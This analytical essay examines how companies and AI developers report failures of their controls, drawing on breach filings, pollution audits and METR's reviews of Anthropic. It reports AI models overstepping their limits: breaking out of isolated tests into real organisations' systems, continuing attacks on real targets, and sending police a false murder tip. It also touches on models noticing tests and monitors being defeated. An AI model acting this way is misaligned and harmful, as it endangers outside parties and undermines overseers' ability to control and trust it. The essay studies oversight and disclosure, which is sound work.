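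Evidence on the quality of companies' breach filings is mixed. Bloomberg Law's *2024’s SEC Cybersecurity 8-Ks* (2025) found that companies filed quickly but gave only minimal detail. Greenberg Traurig found that later filings gave more information about which systems and data the incident affected, particularly under Item 1.05. Both findings could be right because they cover partly different periods.

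The data vendor edgar.tools analysed Item 1.05 filings up to 2026. Only 1 of 71 named a specific group of attackers. In the first few days, victims often don't know who attacked them, so they weren't necessarily hiding it. The share price was lower five trading days later in 41 of 61 cases, with a median change of −2.4% across the filings. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 1% of the time. Investors therefore seem to learn something from the filings, although the figure doesn't appear to allow for movements in the wider market.

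The same analysis was able to compare the company's risk warnings before and after the incident for 40 filings. All 40 companies had made substantive changes, and 88% mentioned the incident explicitly, whereas Check Point left its paragraph nearly unchanged. But these companies had already announced their breaches, so leaving the old wording would have been conspicuous. The sample excludes companies that quietly decided their breaches were immaterial.

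edgar.tools reports good compliance with the four-day deadline, measured from the day the company decided the incident was material. A company could therefore meet the deadline months after the break-in. To measure the whole delay, an outsider would need to know when the hackers got in, when the company noticed and when its managers judged the incident material. The last date alone doesn't show how long the company took to investigate and decide.

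### When the number of victims keeps rising

Some breaches look worse every few months because the company is still counting the people affected. In February 2024, criminals attacked Change Healthcare, a UnitedHealth subsidiary that processes medical payments for much of the United States. The stated number of people affected then rose on three occasions.

| Date | People affected |
|---|---|
| July 2024 | 500 |
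| October 2024 | 100 million |
| January 2025 | 190 million |
| July 2025 | 192.7 million |

The first figure was so low because it was a placeholder. American health companies must report larger breaches to the health department, which publishes those affecting 500 people or more, and companies often enter about that number before they have finished counting. UnitedHealth had warned in April 2024 that the stolen data could cover "a substantial proportion of people in America". In May its chief executive told Congress that this might be about a third, or roughly 110 million people. The 500 figure might therefore have misled someone who looked only at the government's list, but not someone who had followed these statements.

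The estimate of a third was still much too low, since 192.7 million is more than half the population. A wrong early estimate does not overstate the company's controls if it reflected the evidence available at the time. UnitedHealth had to work out whose details were in a huge collection of files, many of them from other companies. The delay also harmed people, because they could not protect themselves until they knew that criminals had their records.

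A rising victim count is poor evidence of dishonesty, because the figure will almost certainly rise if a company announces only the victims it has confirmed. Honest estimates of the final total, however, should sometimes be too high. A company whose estimates always turn out too low is either unlucky or favouring optimistic figures, and readers should adjust its next estimate upwards. Companies could avoid much of this confusion by publishing both the confirmed number and a plausible maximum.

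In December 2023 the genetic-testing company 23andMe told investors that hackers had got into about 14,000 user accounts, or 0.1% of the total. It said the hackers had used these accounts to reach "a significant number" of files about other users' ancestry, but didn't say how many. Within days it confirmed to journalists that they had obtained information about 6.9 million people, nearly 500 times the number of accounts it had reported to investors.

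23andMe disclosed that other users were affected, so its filing was not simply false, but it gave a precise figure for the small group and a vague phrase for the large one. The company was minimising the breach if it already had an estimate of 6.9 million when it filed. If its staff finished that count over the following weekend, the filing was an honest but incomplete early report. Outsiders would need the dates of the company's internal estimates to tell which happened, and they rarely see those unless a regulator or a court obtains them.

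## What AI developers have said about their controls, and what came out later

When an AI developer's controls fail, the developer usually writes the first account, as hacked companies do. Developers also make claims about their controls before anything goes wrong. A new model usually comes with a system card, which describes how the developer tested the model and what the tests found. A safety framework sets out which dangers the developer will assess and what safeguards those dangers would require. Under its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, according to the company's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Developers also make shorter claims in advertisements and press statements, which reach far more people.

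### Two recent safety statements

In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic argues at length that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Much of the argument concerns misalignment, where a model acts in ways its developer did not intend. OpenAI made a much shorter statement in October, in reply to lawsuits from eight American states. Levy's *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (2026) and *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) report the statement. The table sorts some of the claims by how far an outsider can check them.

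| | Anthropic, August 2026 | OpenAI, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider can verify | How its released models behave | ChatGPT has parental controls and break reminders |
| Rests on unpublished evidence | How well its monitors watch agents inside the company | Teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average |
| Judgement | Catastrophic harm from unknown, pervasive misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated" | The protections are "industry-leading" |

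Neither one accident nor a year without accidents could show whether "somewhat likely" was accurate. The wording does at least express doubt, unlike "our containment is robust." Anthropic also lists as a limitation that its models may notice tests more often than the company believes. The report includes a review by Claude, but this is not independent evidence because Claude is judging the case for its own safety.

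OpenAI's average of 15 minutes is weak evidence of safety even if it is accurate, because a small number of teenagers could still be talking to ChatGPT for hours. The comparison is not a ranking of the two companies, since one statement is a formal assessment and the other is a reply to a lawsuit, and OpenAI also publishes system cards.

People who see a company's private evidence can still disagree with its judgement. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, read a private version of Anthropic's risk report and other internal data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR's reviewers think those models may already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

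### Established: Anthropic's first account of its summer incidents

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and, on July 30, reported three incidents in which Claude had gained access to real organisations' systems during hacking exercises (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). Claude had been told in its prompts that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

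Anthropic published a longer analysis on September 9, and several of its July claims had changed.

| July 30 | September 9 |
|---|---|
| There were three incidents | There was a fourth, from January |
| They were closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models | The models showed biased reasoning and recklessness |
| The newest model stopped once it realised its target was real, a hopeful sign | It kept attacking in most reruns, so the stop may have been luck |
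| The safeguards on publicly available models would have blocked the behaviour | One model's classifiers would have blocked all three incidents, and auto mode two of the three |

The most important change was in Anthropic's explanation of the cause. In July the company based it on the reasoning the models wrote as they worked, in which they often called the real internet a simulation. By September its researchers had rerun parts of the incidents with altered evidence and studied the models' internal activity. They concluded that the models had tended to interpret the evidence in whatever way let them continue the task. Anthropic now says it "should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed".

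The July claim was therefore an overstatement, because the evidence for it was too weak. Anthropic had hedged it, writing that the line between the two kinds of failure was not perfectly sharp and that it would update the post if details changed. Anthropic corrected the claim within six weeks, whereas MORSECORP took eleven months to correct its security score.

Anthropic attributes the weak first analysis to its wish to disclose quickly. That is a fair reason, because waiting for certainty would leave the public uninformed for longer. But people who read the first version may never see the second. For instance, Fox Business' *Anthropic says AI models accessed systems of 3 real organizations during testing* repeated the company's statement that Claude had assumed everything it first encountered was part of the simulation.

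None of the revisions made the incidents look milder. The claim about safeguards needed the least correction. The July post gave no test results to support it, but Anthropic has since run its own tests and found that the classifiers on its Fable 5 model would have blocked all three original incidents. It also found that a new monitor, which reviews models' reasoning after the fact, would have missed the incident that worried the company most.

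Anthropic missed the fourth incident because its first search left out a group of transcripts. Staff noticed the omission in August while gathering material for METR to review, so preparing for an outside review helped correct the record before the review began. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

This is reassuring, but four known cases are a small test of a search. One that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time:

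0.5⁴ ≈ 6%

The people who designed the search also knew what those four incidents looked like, so those four would have been easier to find than a fifth that nobody knew about.

### Three rates for similar behaviour

In the July figures, six of the 141,006 runs led to a break-in, or about 0.004%. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, got a very different result when it gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. With so few runs, the true rate in that exercise could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 35%.

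Anthropic later simulated one of its incidents. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of trials, and two newer models in about 30%.

All these figures could be correct, so a company quoting 0.004% to reassure people and a critic quoting 80% could both be telling the truth. The first figure counts every run in which any Claude model might have reached the internet, whatever the task. The others cover particular models in situations likely to cause trouble. In both the original incidents and the AISI test, the models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its public products, so the figures do not measure how often those products fail.

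### Established: a false murder tip

On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic was testing the model by giving it tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which had a police tip form. Neither the police nor the company knew about the tip until Anthropic found it in its logs on September 28, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Anthropic told the police on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026), and published its own account two days later.

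Philadelphia police said their system had flagged Claude's false homicide tip as spam and nobody had passed it on for investigation. They still called the delay "unacceptable", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). They learned of the tip 81 days after Claude sent it. Anthropic took 72 of those days to notice the tip and 9 to report it, so better monitoring would have helped much more than a stricter reporting deadline.

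On September 9, Anthropic reported that its large search had found nothing else as severe as the four break-ins. The false tip is consistent with that report, because a false tip in a spam folder is much less serious than a break-in. But the same post said that new live monitors "catch these behaviors reliably". This referred to the hacking incidents, and it would have been a mistake to read it as covering whatever Claude might do on the internet. A month later, the company switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught behaviour like the false tip.

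### Alleged: eight states against OpenAI

On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws. They allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, reinforces users' delusions and helps people plan violence. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from telling parents or friends what they have told it. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, accused the company of lying to the public by claiming that ChatGPT is safe.

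OpenAI answered that it had built protections for younger users that many competitors lack, and that "no system can be perfect". The states have not yet proved their claims. Florida had already sued in June and British Columbia in September, and *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* counts dozens of private suits. The number of lawsuits does not show how often the safeguards fail.

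Proof that ChatGPT had harmed some users would not settle whether OpenAI overstated its safeguards, because a product this popular could produce some terrible conversations even if the safeguards stopped nearly all of them. The share of dangerous conversations that the safeguards stop would be more useful to know, but neither Bird's statement nor OpenAI's reply gives that figure. The lawsuits might reveal it, as the SEC's case against SolarWinds revealed internal reviews.

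### Disclosed voluntarily: faults that nobody outside had found

Anthropic could probably have kept quiet about its July incidents. It had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in. However, Fortune (2026) reports that a disclosure by its competitor OpenAI had prompted Anthropic to search its records.

Anthropic made further admissions on August 31 in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The company had relied largely on a single layer of defence in the exercises that went wrong. It had watched some high-risk evaluations in real time, but generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts afterwards. It had also found faults in more than 10% of its training environments during a month-long freeze that began in April.

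Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed automated warnings about these training environments as false alarms, and the faulty environments stayed in use. A monitor's catch rate can therefore overstate how well the whole control works. If a monitor flags 90% of problems and reviewers wrongly dismiss a fifth of its warnings, the company acts on only

0.90 × 0.80 = 72%

The August risk report also included unflattering disclosures. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz lists among them a case of unmonitored and unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources.

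These disclosures count in Anthropic's favour, because a company that cared only about its image would have left most of them out. They are weaker evidence that the company has disclosed everything important. Companies find it easier to disclose a fault when they can also announce a repair, and much of the August 31 post describes repairs. Faults that a company has not found or does not know how to fix are less likely to appear.

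Like diligent laboratories, companies that are frank about their failures risk looking worse than companies that say nothing. Anthropic accounts for many of the public examples partly because it publishes so much about its own failures. Its large share of the examples is not a reason to think its controls are worse than its competitors'.

### Details withheld for security, or from competitors

In its October report, Anthropic did not name the organisations whose websites Claude had misused. It said the organisations had asked not to be named and that naming them could expose weaknesses in their systems. It gave less detail about each case for the same reasons, and it had notified the government agencies involved. Those reasons justify withholding names and technical details, but they would not justify withholding dates or the number of cases.

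Companies also withhold information to keep it from competitors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up research at the company. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its main conclusions, and it listed the important evidence it could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing.

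That assessment concerned the pace of research, which is not a safety control. But if a company redacted the tests of a monitor in the same way, outsiders would have to rely on METR's interpretation of them. METR says much of the redacted evidence in that assessment had several plausible interpretations.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) note in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have removed any part of their review or vetoed it entirely. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change any of their conclusions.

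### How far the evidence from other fields carries over

AI developers have much the same reasons as laboratories and security companies to overstate how well their controls work, but the failure rates from those fields can't be applied to AI developers. For instance, the share of accidents that Belgian laboratory staff report depends on what they notice and fear, so it is of little use in estimating how many incidents an AI company records.

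AI developers have a clear advantage over laboratories because they can log what their agents do and search the logs later. Anthropic found its January incident in August. Laboratories often have no such record to search when a worker falls ill.

But a log is useful only if it is complete and accurate. METR spent six days investigating at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in and found that 7% of the transcripts it examined were spoofed, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. METR also counted about 700 agents that took part in the attack, while Anthropic's July summary of OpenAI's disclosure mentioned "several" models. Both can be right, because a single model can run as many agents at once, but few readers of the summary would have guessed that so many agents were involved.

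AI systems also change much faster than most laboratory equipment. METR's November review of the August risk report assessed the models Anthropic had on July 15, sixteen weeks before the review came out. By September, Anthropic had published test results for newer models. Dugway used radiation to kill anthrax spores for more than a decade, so an outside test of its method could have stayed useful for years.

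People may not recognise a failure in an AI system even with a complete record, whereas a laboratory that sees bacteria grow in a dish knows that some of them were alive. Anthropic, for example, had the transcripts of its three July incidents and still misjudged at first how far the models were at fault.

Unlike anthrax spores, a model may also notice a test and behave differently. In the summer incidents, the models mistook real systems for part of a test, or at least wrote that they had. In either case, a developer can test carefully and report the result honestly but still give outsiders the wrong idea of how the model will behave in real use. These differences make accidental overstatement easier, but they do not show that AI developers overstate more often than other operators.

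### How few claims outsiders have checked

Outsiders have published very few checks of AI developers' controls, and METR has done many of them. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025), Bowman, Wagner and colleagues judged the risk that Anthropic's models would cause a catastrophe by acting on their own to be "very low, but not fully negligible". METR reviewed the report and thought its conclusions about the reliability of monitoring might be overconfident. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) found that a later Anthropic report generally presented its evidence clearly but could have used more analysis in places.

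In February and March 2026, METR also ran a pilot assessment of agents working inside Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, which URIBurner summarises in *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*. The pilot is a good start, but it cannot cover every control at each company.

Reviewing a company's argument can reveal weak reasoning, but measuring how well a control works requires testing it. METR (2026) describes one such test, in which a skilled researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic examining the software that monitors its agents. The researcher could defeat the existing monitors with modest effort, but METR concluded that current models would find this very hard. Quoting only one of these findings would understate or overstate how well the monitors work.

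These checks cannot show how often developers overstate their controls, because they cover companies that agreed to let METR in, and often reports that those companies chose to write. The known corrections are not a representative sample either, because they come from claims that someone had a reason to re-examine. No one has published a study that tests a random sample of AI developers' control claims, so it is not yet known whether developers overstate one claim in twenty or one in two.

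## Audits: who chooses the auditor, who pays, and what the auditor may see

Most outsiders who have checked an AI developer's controls with inside access did so at the developer's invitation, on terms it accepted. This is normal for audits, in which someone outside an operator examines its claims or practices. In many industries the operator chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient. The best evidence of how much this matters comes from an experiment with factories in western India.

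### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required plants that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor. The auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and sends the results to the plant and the state regulator. The plant normally chooses and pays the auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

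Under the old rules, an audit team could take on at most 15 plants a year, an audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. Despite these restrictions, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported, judging by the prices plants paid. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, but plants reported paying 24,000 on average, and plants and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200).

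The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four features:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. A second, independent inspection of this kind is a back-check.
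- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked some plants under the old system, without warning their auditors. This let the researchers compare reported and actual pollution under both systems. In the last two rows below, which cover only dust from boiler chimneys, "just under" the legal limit means between 75% and 100% of it.

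| | Plant chose and paid the auditor | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
| Dust readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings just under the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the dust limit, while back-checks found that 59% did. Auditors mostly reported readings just under the limit, since much lower ones might have looked suspicious. The new system greatly reduced this practice but did not end it.

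Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one, where their income didn't depend on pleasing the plant. Duflo and colleagues found that these firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a plant under the new system. Because the comparison is within the same firms, the new system can't have improved reporting just by attracting more honest auditors.

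About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the fall came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The researchers say this is because the regulator tends to reserve its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

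The regulator did impose those penalties, cutting off water or electricity at about 10% of the plants in the year before the experiment. Better audits might have made the reports more accurate without reducing pollution if nobody had been willing to act on them.

### Which of the four changes mattered?

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution at plants under the new system rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the pay had an effect of its own. Auditors under the old system also seemed to report more accurately if they had recently been back-checked elsewhere. But neither comparison was randomised, and the researchers describe the second as tentative.

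They also argue that the parts depend on each other. Back-checks are a weak deterrent if a reputation for leniency still wins clients. An auditor who cannot lose the client may still skip measurements if the fee does not cover them. And if no one checks the work, a well-paid auditor can still take a bribe.

Back-checks become much more powerful when an auditor cheats repeatedly. Suppose each report has an independent 20% chance of a back-check. A single false report escapes 80% of the time, but the chance that ten false reports all escape is

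0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11%

An AI developer might commission only one or two audits a year, so back-checking one audit in five would not deter much. Back-checks would have to sample individual findings within an audit instead.

The experiment is limited evidence about AI. About 30% of the plants submitted no audit report each year, although the main results hardly changed when the researchers adjusted for this. The researchers also caution that the results may not apply to other industries. Pollution auditors and back-checkers used the same instruments to measure the same chemicals against a legal limit, but many claims about AI can't be checked against a comparable standard. The claim about the 99% monitor is easier to check than most, because a second team could rerun the test if the developer had kept the agents' transcripts.

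Auditors in Gujarat also arranged their visits in advance, even under the new system, so a plant could switch on its filters just for the day. The unannounced back-checks made this tactic less useful. AI developers could similarly watch their agents more closely during an audit than in an ordinary week.

### Clients with more to spend

Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia, who compared two agencies' credit ratings of the same companies. One agency was paid by the companies it rated, and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. This is what one would expect if agencies rated valuable clients more generously, but the study was not an experiment, and companies that bring in a lot of business may differ in other ways.

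Another 2011 study, by Griffin and Tang, compared two teams at a single rating agency. The team that monitored complex debt products after the sale judged them more accurately than the team that dealt with the business side. Both teams presumably had access to similar expertise, so expertise alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

Choosing the auditor can distort the results even if every auditor is honest. Suppose a monitor is too weak to deserve a pass, and each competent auditor has a 20% chance of passing it by mistake. A developer that can try five auditors and publish only the best result will get a pass

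1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

of the time. None of the five has done anything wrong. Readers could correct for this if they knew about the other four audits, so a rule that developers must disclose every audit they commission would help, even if they continued to choose the auditors.

### What an AI audit would cover

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits for the developers of the most capable AI systems. Auditors would verify companies' claims about safety and security and compare their practices with regulations, good industry practice and their own policies. They would need access to non-public information to do this.

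The audits would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI system, theft of models or data, and wider social harms such as addiction to AI. They would examine the whole company as well as individual models, because an unreleased model can still cause harm inside the company. An auditor who tested only the 99% monitor might confirm the figure without noticing that the agents handling payments had no monitor.

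The proposal grades audits by assurance level, or how much confidence an audit can give based on its access, depth and independence. Brundage and colleagues recommend Level 1, the best of current practice, as a starting point for all frontier developers, and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. Level 2 auditors see more private information, rely less on the company's own statements and examine the company more broadly. Auditors at Levels 3 and 4 would assume progressively less, but nobody yet has the technology or organisation to carry out such audits.

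The table applies the four levels to the 99% monitor. The examples are illustrations, not requirements in the proposal.

| Level | What the auditor might do | What a reader must still take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Examine the test results the developer supplies and run a few tests on the monitor | The developer supplied all the relevant results, and the monitor is the one it really uses |
| 2 | Read internal test records, interview staff and list every agent the company runs | The records are genuine and nothing important is missing |
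| 3 | Check the records against other evidence from the company's systems | Nobody has made an elaborate effort to deceive the auditor |
| 4 | Rule out any deception big enough to change the conclusion | The auditor is competent, and the result still applies |

A Level 1 audit could expose a plainly false figure, but it might not reveal that the developer ran six tests and reported only the best result, because the auditor would depend on the developer to mention the other five. A Level 2 auditor would have a good chance of finding them.

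Even Level 4 would leave honest mistakes, such as failing to test for a kind of harmful action because nobody at the developer thought of it. Auditors would need their own ideas about what to test to find these mistakes, so Brundage and colleagues want them to choose their own measures instead of just validating the company's.

They also want each audit result to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. The finding on the 99% monitor would lapse when the developer switched to more capable agents, so the company could no longer quote it as current. Most certificates run for a fixed period instead, as the defence department's three-year self-assessments do.

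Several people who wrote the proposal work for organisations that evaluate AI, including METR, and would probably gain if audits became standard. The levels still deserve consideration because they make it harder for an evaluator to present a light review as a thorough one.

### METR's new access to Anthropic

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a team from METR "employee-like access". METR can publish its conclusions without a company veto, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic has given the six METR employees equipment and workspace, and can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

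In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it wants to be accountable for its safety decisions but cannot publish everything relevant to them, because some details could help criminals or competitors. It therefore lets evaluators see the details and publish their conclusions. It says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and has begun talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

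The terms of METR's work at Anthropic varied a great deal during the autumn.

| Review published | What METR relied on | What Anthropic could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| September 1, on Claude Mythos 5.1 | Mainly information from Anthropic, plus a few of METR's own tests | Review and edit it before METR signed off |
| October 20, on misalignment | One document, Anthropic's internal risk report | Veto it or redact any part |
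| November 5, on risks from automated research | A private version of the risk report and extensive other internal data | Redact non-public information |

For the September review, METR (2026) had Anthropic's results on 212 benchmarks, its answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with one staff member. METR could also test the model for ten working days. A reader who knew only that METR had "evaluated" the model might have assumed the review was much more independent. METR, to its credit, stated these conditions at the top of its summary.

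The November terms were a clear improvement. Anthropic could still remove confidential details, but METR had the right to tell readers about the removals and say whether any findings depended significantly on the missing details. Readers can then at least discount a conclusion whose main support was removed.

An earlier review of four companies gave readers less warning about redactions. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), any company could withdraw partway through for any reason and could redact or anonymise its private information. METR explicitly mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it removed some interesting supporting details without marking where.

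A right to withdraw lets companies with embarrassing results leave, which makes those that remain look better than the industry as a whole. Milgrom's salesman creates the same problem by showing only his best results. Letting companies leave may have been necessary to get them to join a pilot, but future reports could reduce the problem by naming every company that started.

### A pledge to hire auditors

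In September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and agreed to engage external auditors by December 31. Anthropic, one of the six, says the pledge is to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. The pledge is voluntary and sets no deadline for finishing an audit.

A company could therefore keep its promise by signing a contract on December 31, and outsiders might learn nothing for another year. A promise to work with an evaluator also doesn't specify how much the evaluator will see. METR's reviews of October 20 and November 5 both involved an independent evaluator, but one relied on a single document written by the company, and the other on extensive internal data.

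The accord is still useful, because a public deadline makes it embarrassing to do nothing. Outsiders comparing the six companies in January would need to know whom each had hired, what the auditor could see and who controlled the final text. They would learn little from a count of signed contracts about how well anyone had checked the companies' safety controls.

That same month, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a more specific proposal that every frontier AI company give embedded evaluators continuing access so they can verify its safety practices and report incidents. He compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

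### Can embedded evaluators stay independent?

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison between METR and a bank supervisor, because a supervisor is backed by a government, while Anthropic could take away any authority METR has over it. Gyges also argues that METR has too few people and is too close to those it would check.

METR discloses that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. It also works from a shared research centre that hosts some AI companies' staff. According to Gyges, an accountant with ties that close would probably have to step aside from the audit.

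Working inside the company could strengthen such ties. Auditors who eat lunch with a safety team every day may come to share its assumptions, even if no one pressures them. Duflo and colleagues mention research by the psychologist Max Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to remain impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The experiment in Gujarat gives some reason for optimism, because the same audit firms became more truthful when their incentives changed. But those auditors spent about three days a year at each plant, so they had less chance to befriend the people they audited.

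The best evidence against capture is METR's willingness to publish criticism. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used the model, and METR criticised the survey's small sample and the framing of its questions. METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

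METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because other evidence had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. METR said it would probably have disagreed if it had had only the evidence in the report. The risk could therefore be very low even if Anthropic had overstated how well its evidence showed this.

METR also agreed in November that the risk in this area was low. These two agreements are little evidence of its independence, since a captured reviewer and an honest reviewer of a safe company would both have agreed. Its criticisms are better evidence, because a reviewer that mainly wanted to please Anthropic would have had little reason to publish them.

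Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer. In Gujarat, a regulator could punish plants based on an audit. METR can publish an unfavorable finding, which may alarm customers, journalists or legislators, but it can't make Anthropic change a control. Outsiders would probably notice if Anthropic ended the arrangement, but they might not notice if it gradually answered fewer of METR's questions. METR could guard against this by regularly publishing a list of what it had requested and received.

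### Who pays, and in what currency?

METR did its September assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement, which avoids the most obvious conflict in the old Gujarat system. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised around $71 million in funding commitments in six months, so it does not need a fee from any one developer to survive.

An evaluator can need access from a company as well as money. METR says that AI companies have given it access and free use of their models ("tokens"), which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. Access to unreleased models and internal records is even harder to replace. A developer could reward a friendly evaluator with more access later without paying it anything, and an evaluator might soften a criticism to avoid losing access.

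Rules about shares and fees would not remove the auditor's dependence on the company for access. A law that guaranteed any accredited auditor access would reduce it, because the auditor could criticise the company without losing access.

The ordinary conflict of interest over fees will matter more if AI auditing becomes a large commercial business. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial relationships and observe a waiting period when they move between auditing and industry jobs. They also want standard terms to stop companies shopping for a favourable auditor. These rules would help, but the company would still be the auditor's customer, and Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. Gujarat's experience supports that urgency. Its old system had several strict rules, yet auditors still misreported more than a quarter of readings as within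 the limit.

### When the evidence stays secret

Confidentiality can limit what outsiders learn from an audit. Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence in METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at the company. In late November, Liam Byrne, chair of the British parliamentary committee on business and science, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions.

Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on December 4 to give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. White (2026) wrote that the details were highly commercially sensitive and added, "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work." In the letter, White called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

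The commercial reason is plausible, and a parliamentary committee is not well suited to keeping a company's secrets. But Anthropic could let someone else check METR's work without publishing anything. It could show the unredacted report to a second evaluator under the same confidentiality terms, or to the UK AI Security Institute, which already works with the company on safety. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving full audit reports to boards and executives, and in some cases to regulators.

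In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that the evidence itself should be public, because the science of how AI could escape human control is too young for "verifying" and "auditing". Companies do not make standardised claims that an auditor could cleanly confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring the risk. An auditor who reports that a risk is low is therefore offering a judgement, and other experts need to see the evidence to dispute that judgement.

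That objection applies most to broad conclusions. An engineering college can measure the dust in a chimney, but no back-check could confirm in the same way that the risk of a catastrophe is "very low". The objection applies less to narrow claims. Two teams can each count how many of 1,000 recorded harmful actions a monitor caught, and if they disagree, they can compare the cases one by one.

Brundage and colleagues respond to calls for full transparency by arguing that many details are legitimately confidential and require expert interpretation. Both sides can be right about different material. A monitor's miss rate can usually be public, but the technical details of its failures are better suited to a confidential audit.

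### Too few experts, and sometimes too little access

Access is of limited use to people who don't know what to look for. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

Few organisations have that expertise at present, and much depends on one of them, METR. Between late September and early November 2026, METR published a summary of its tests of a new Claude model, two reviews of Anthropic's risk report, testimony to the US Senate on AI incidents, and the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring, done with a researcher from Redwood Research. If METR tends to miss a certain kind of problem, that could affect what the public knows about several competing developers.

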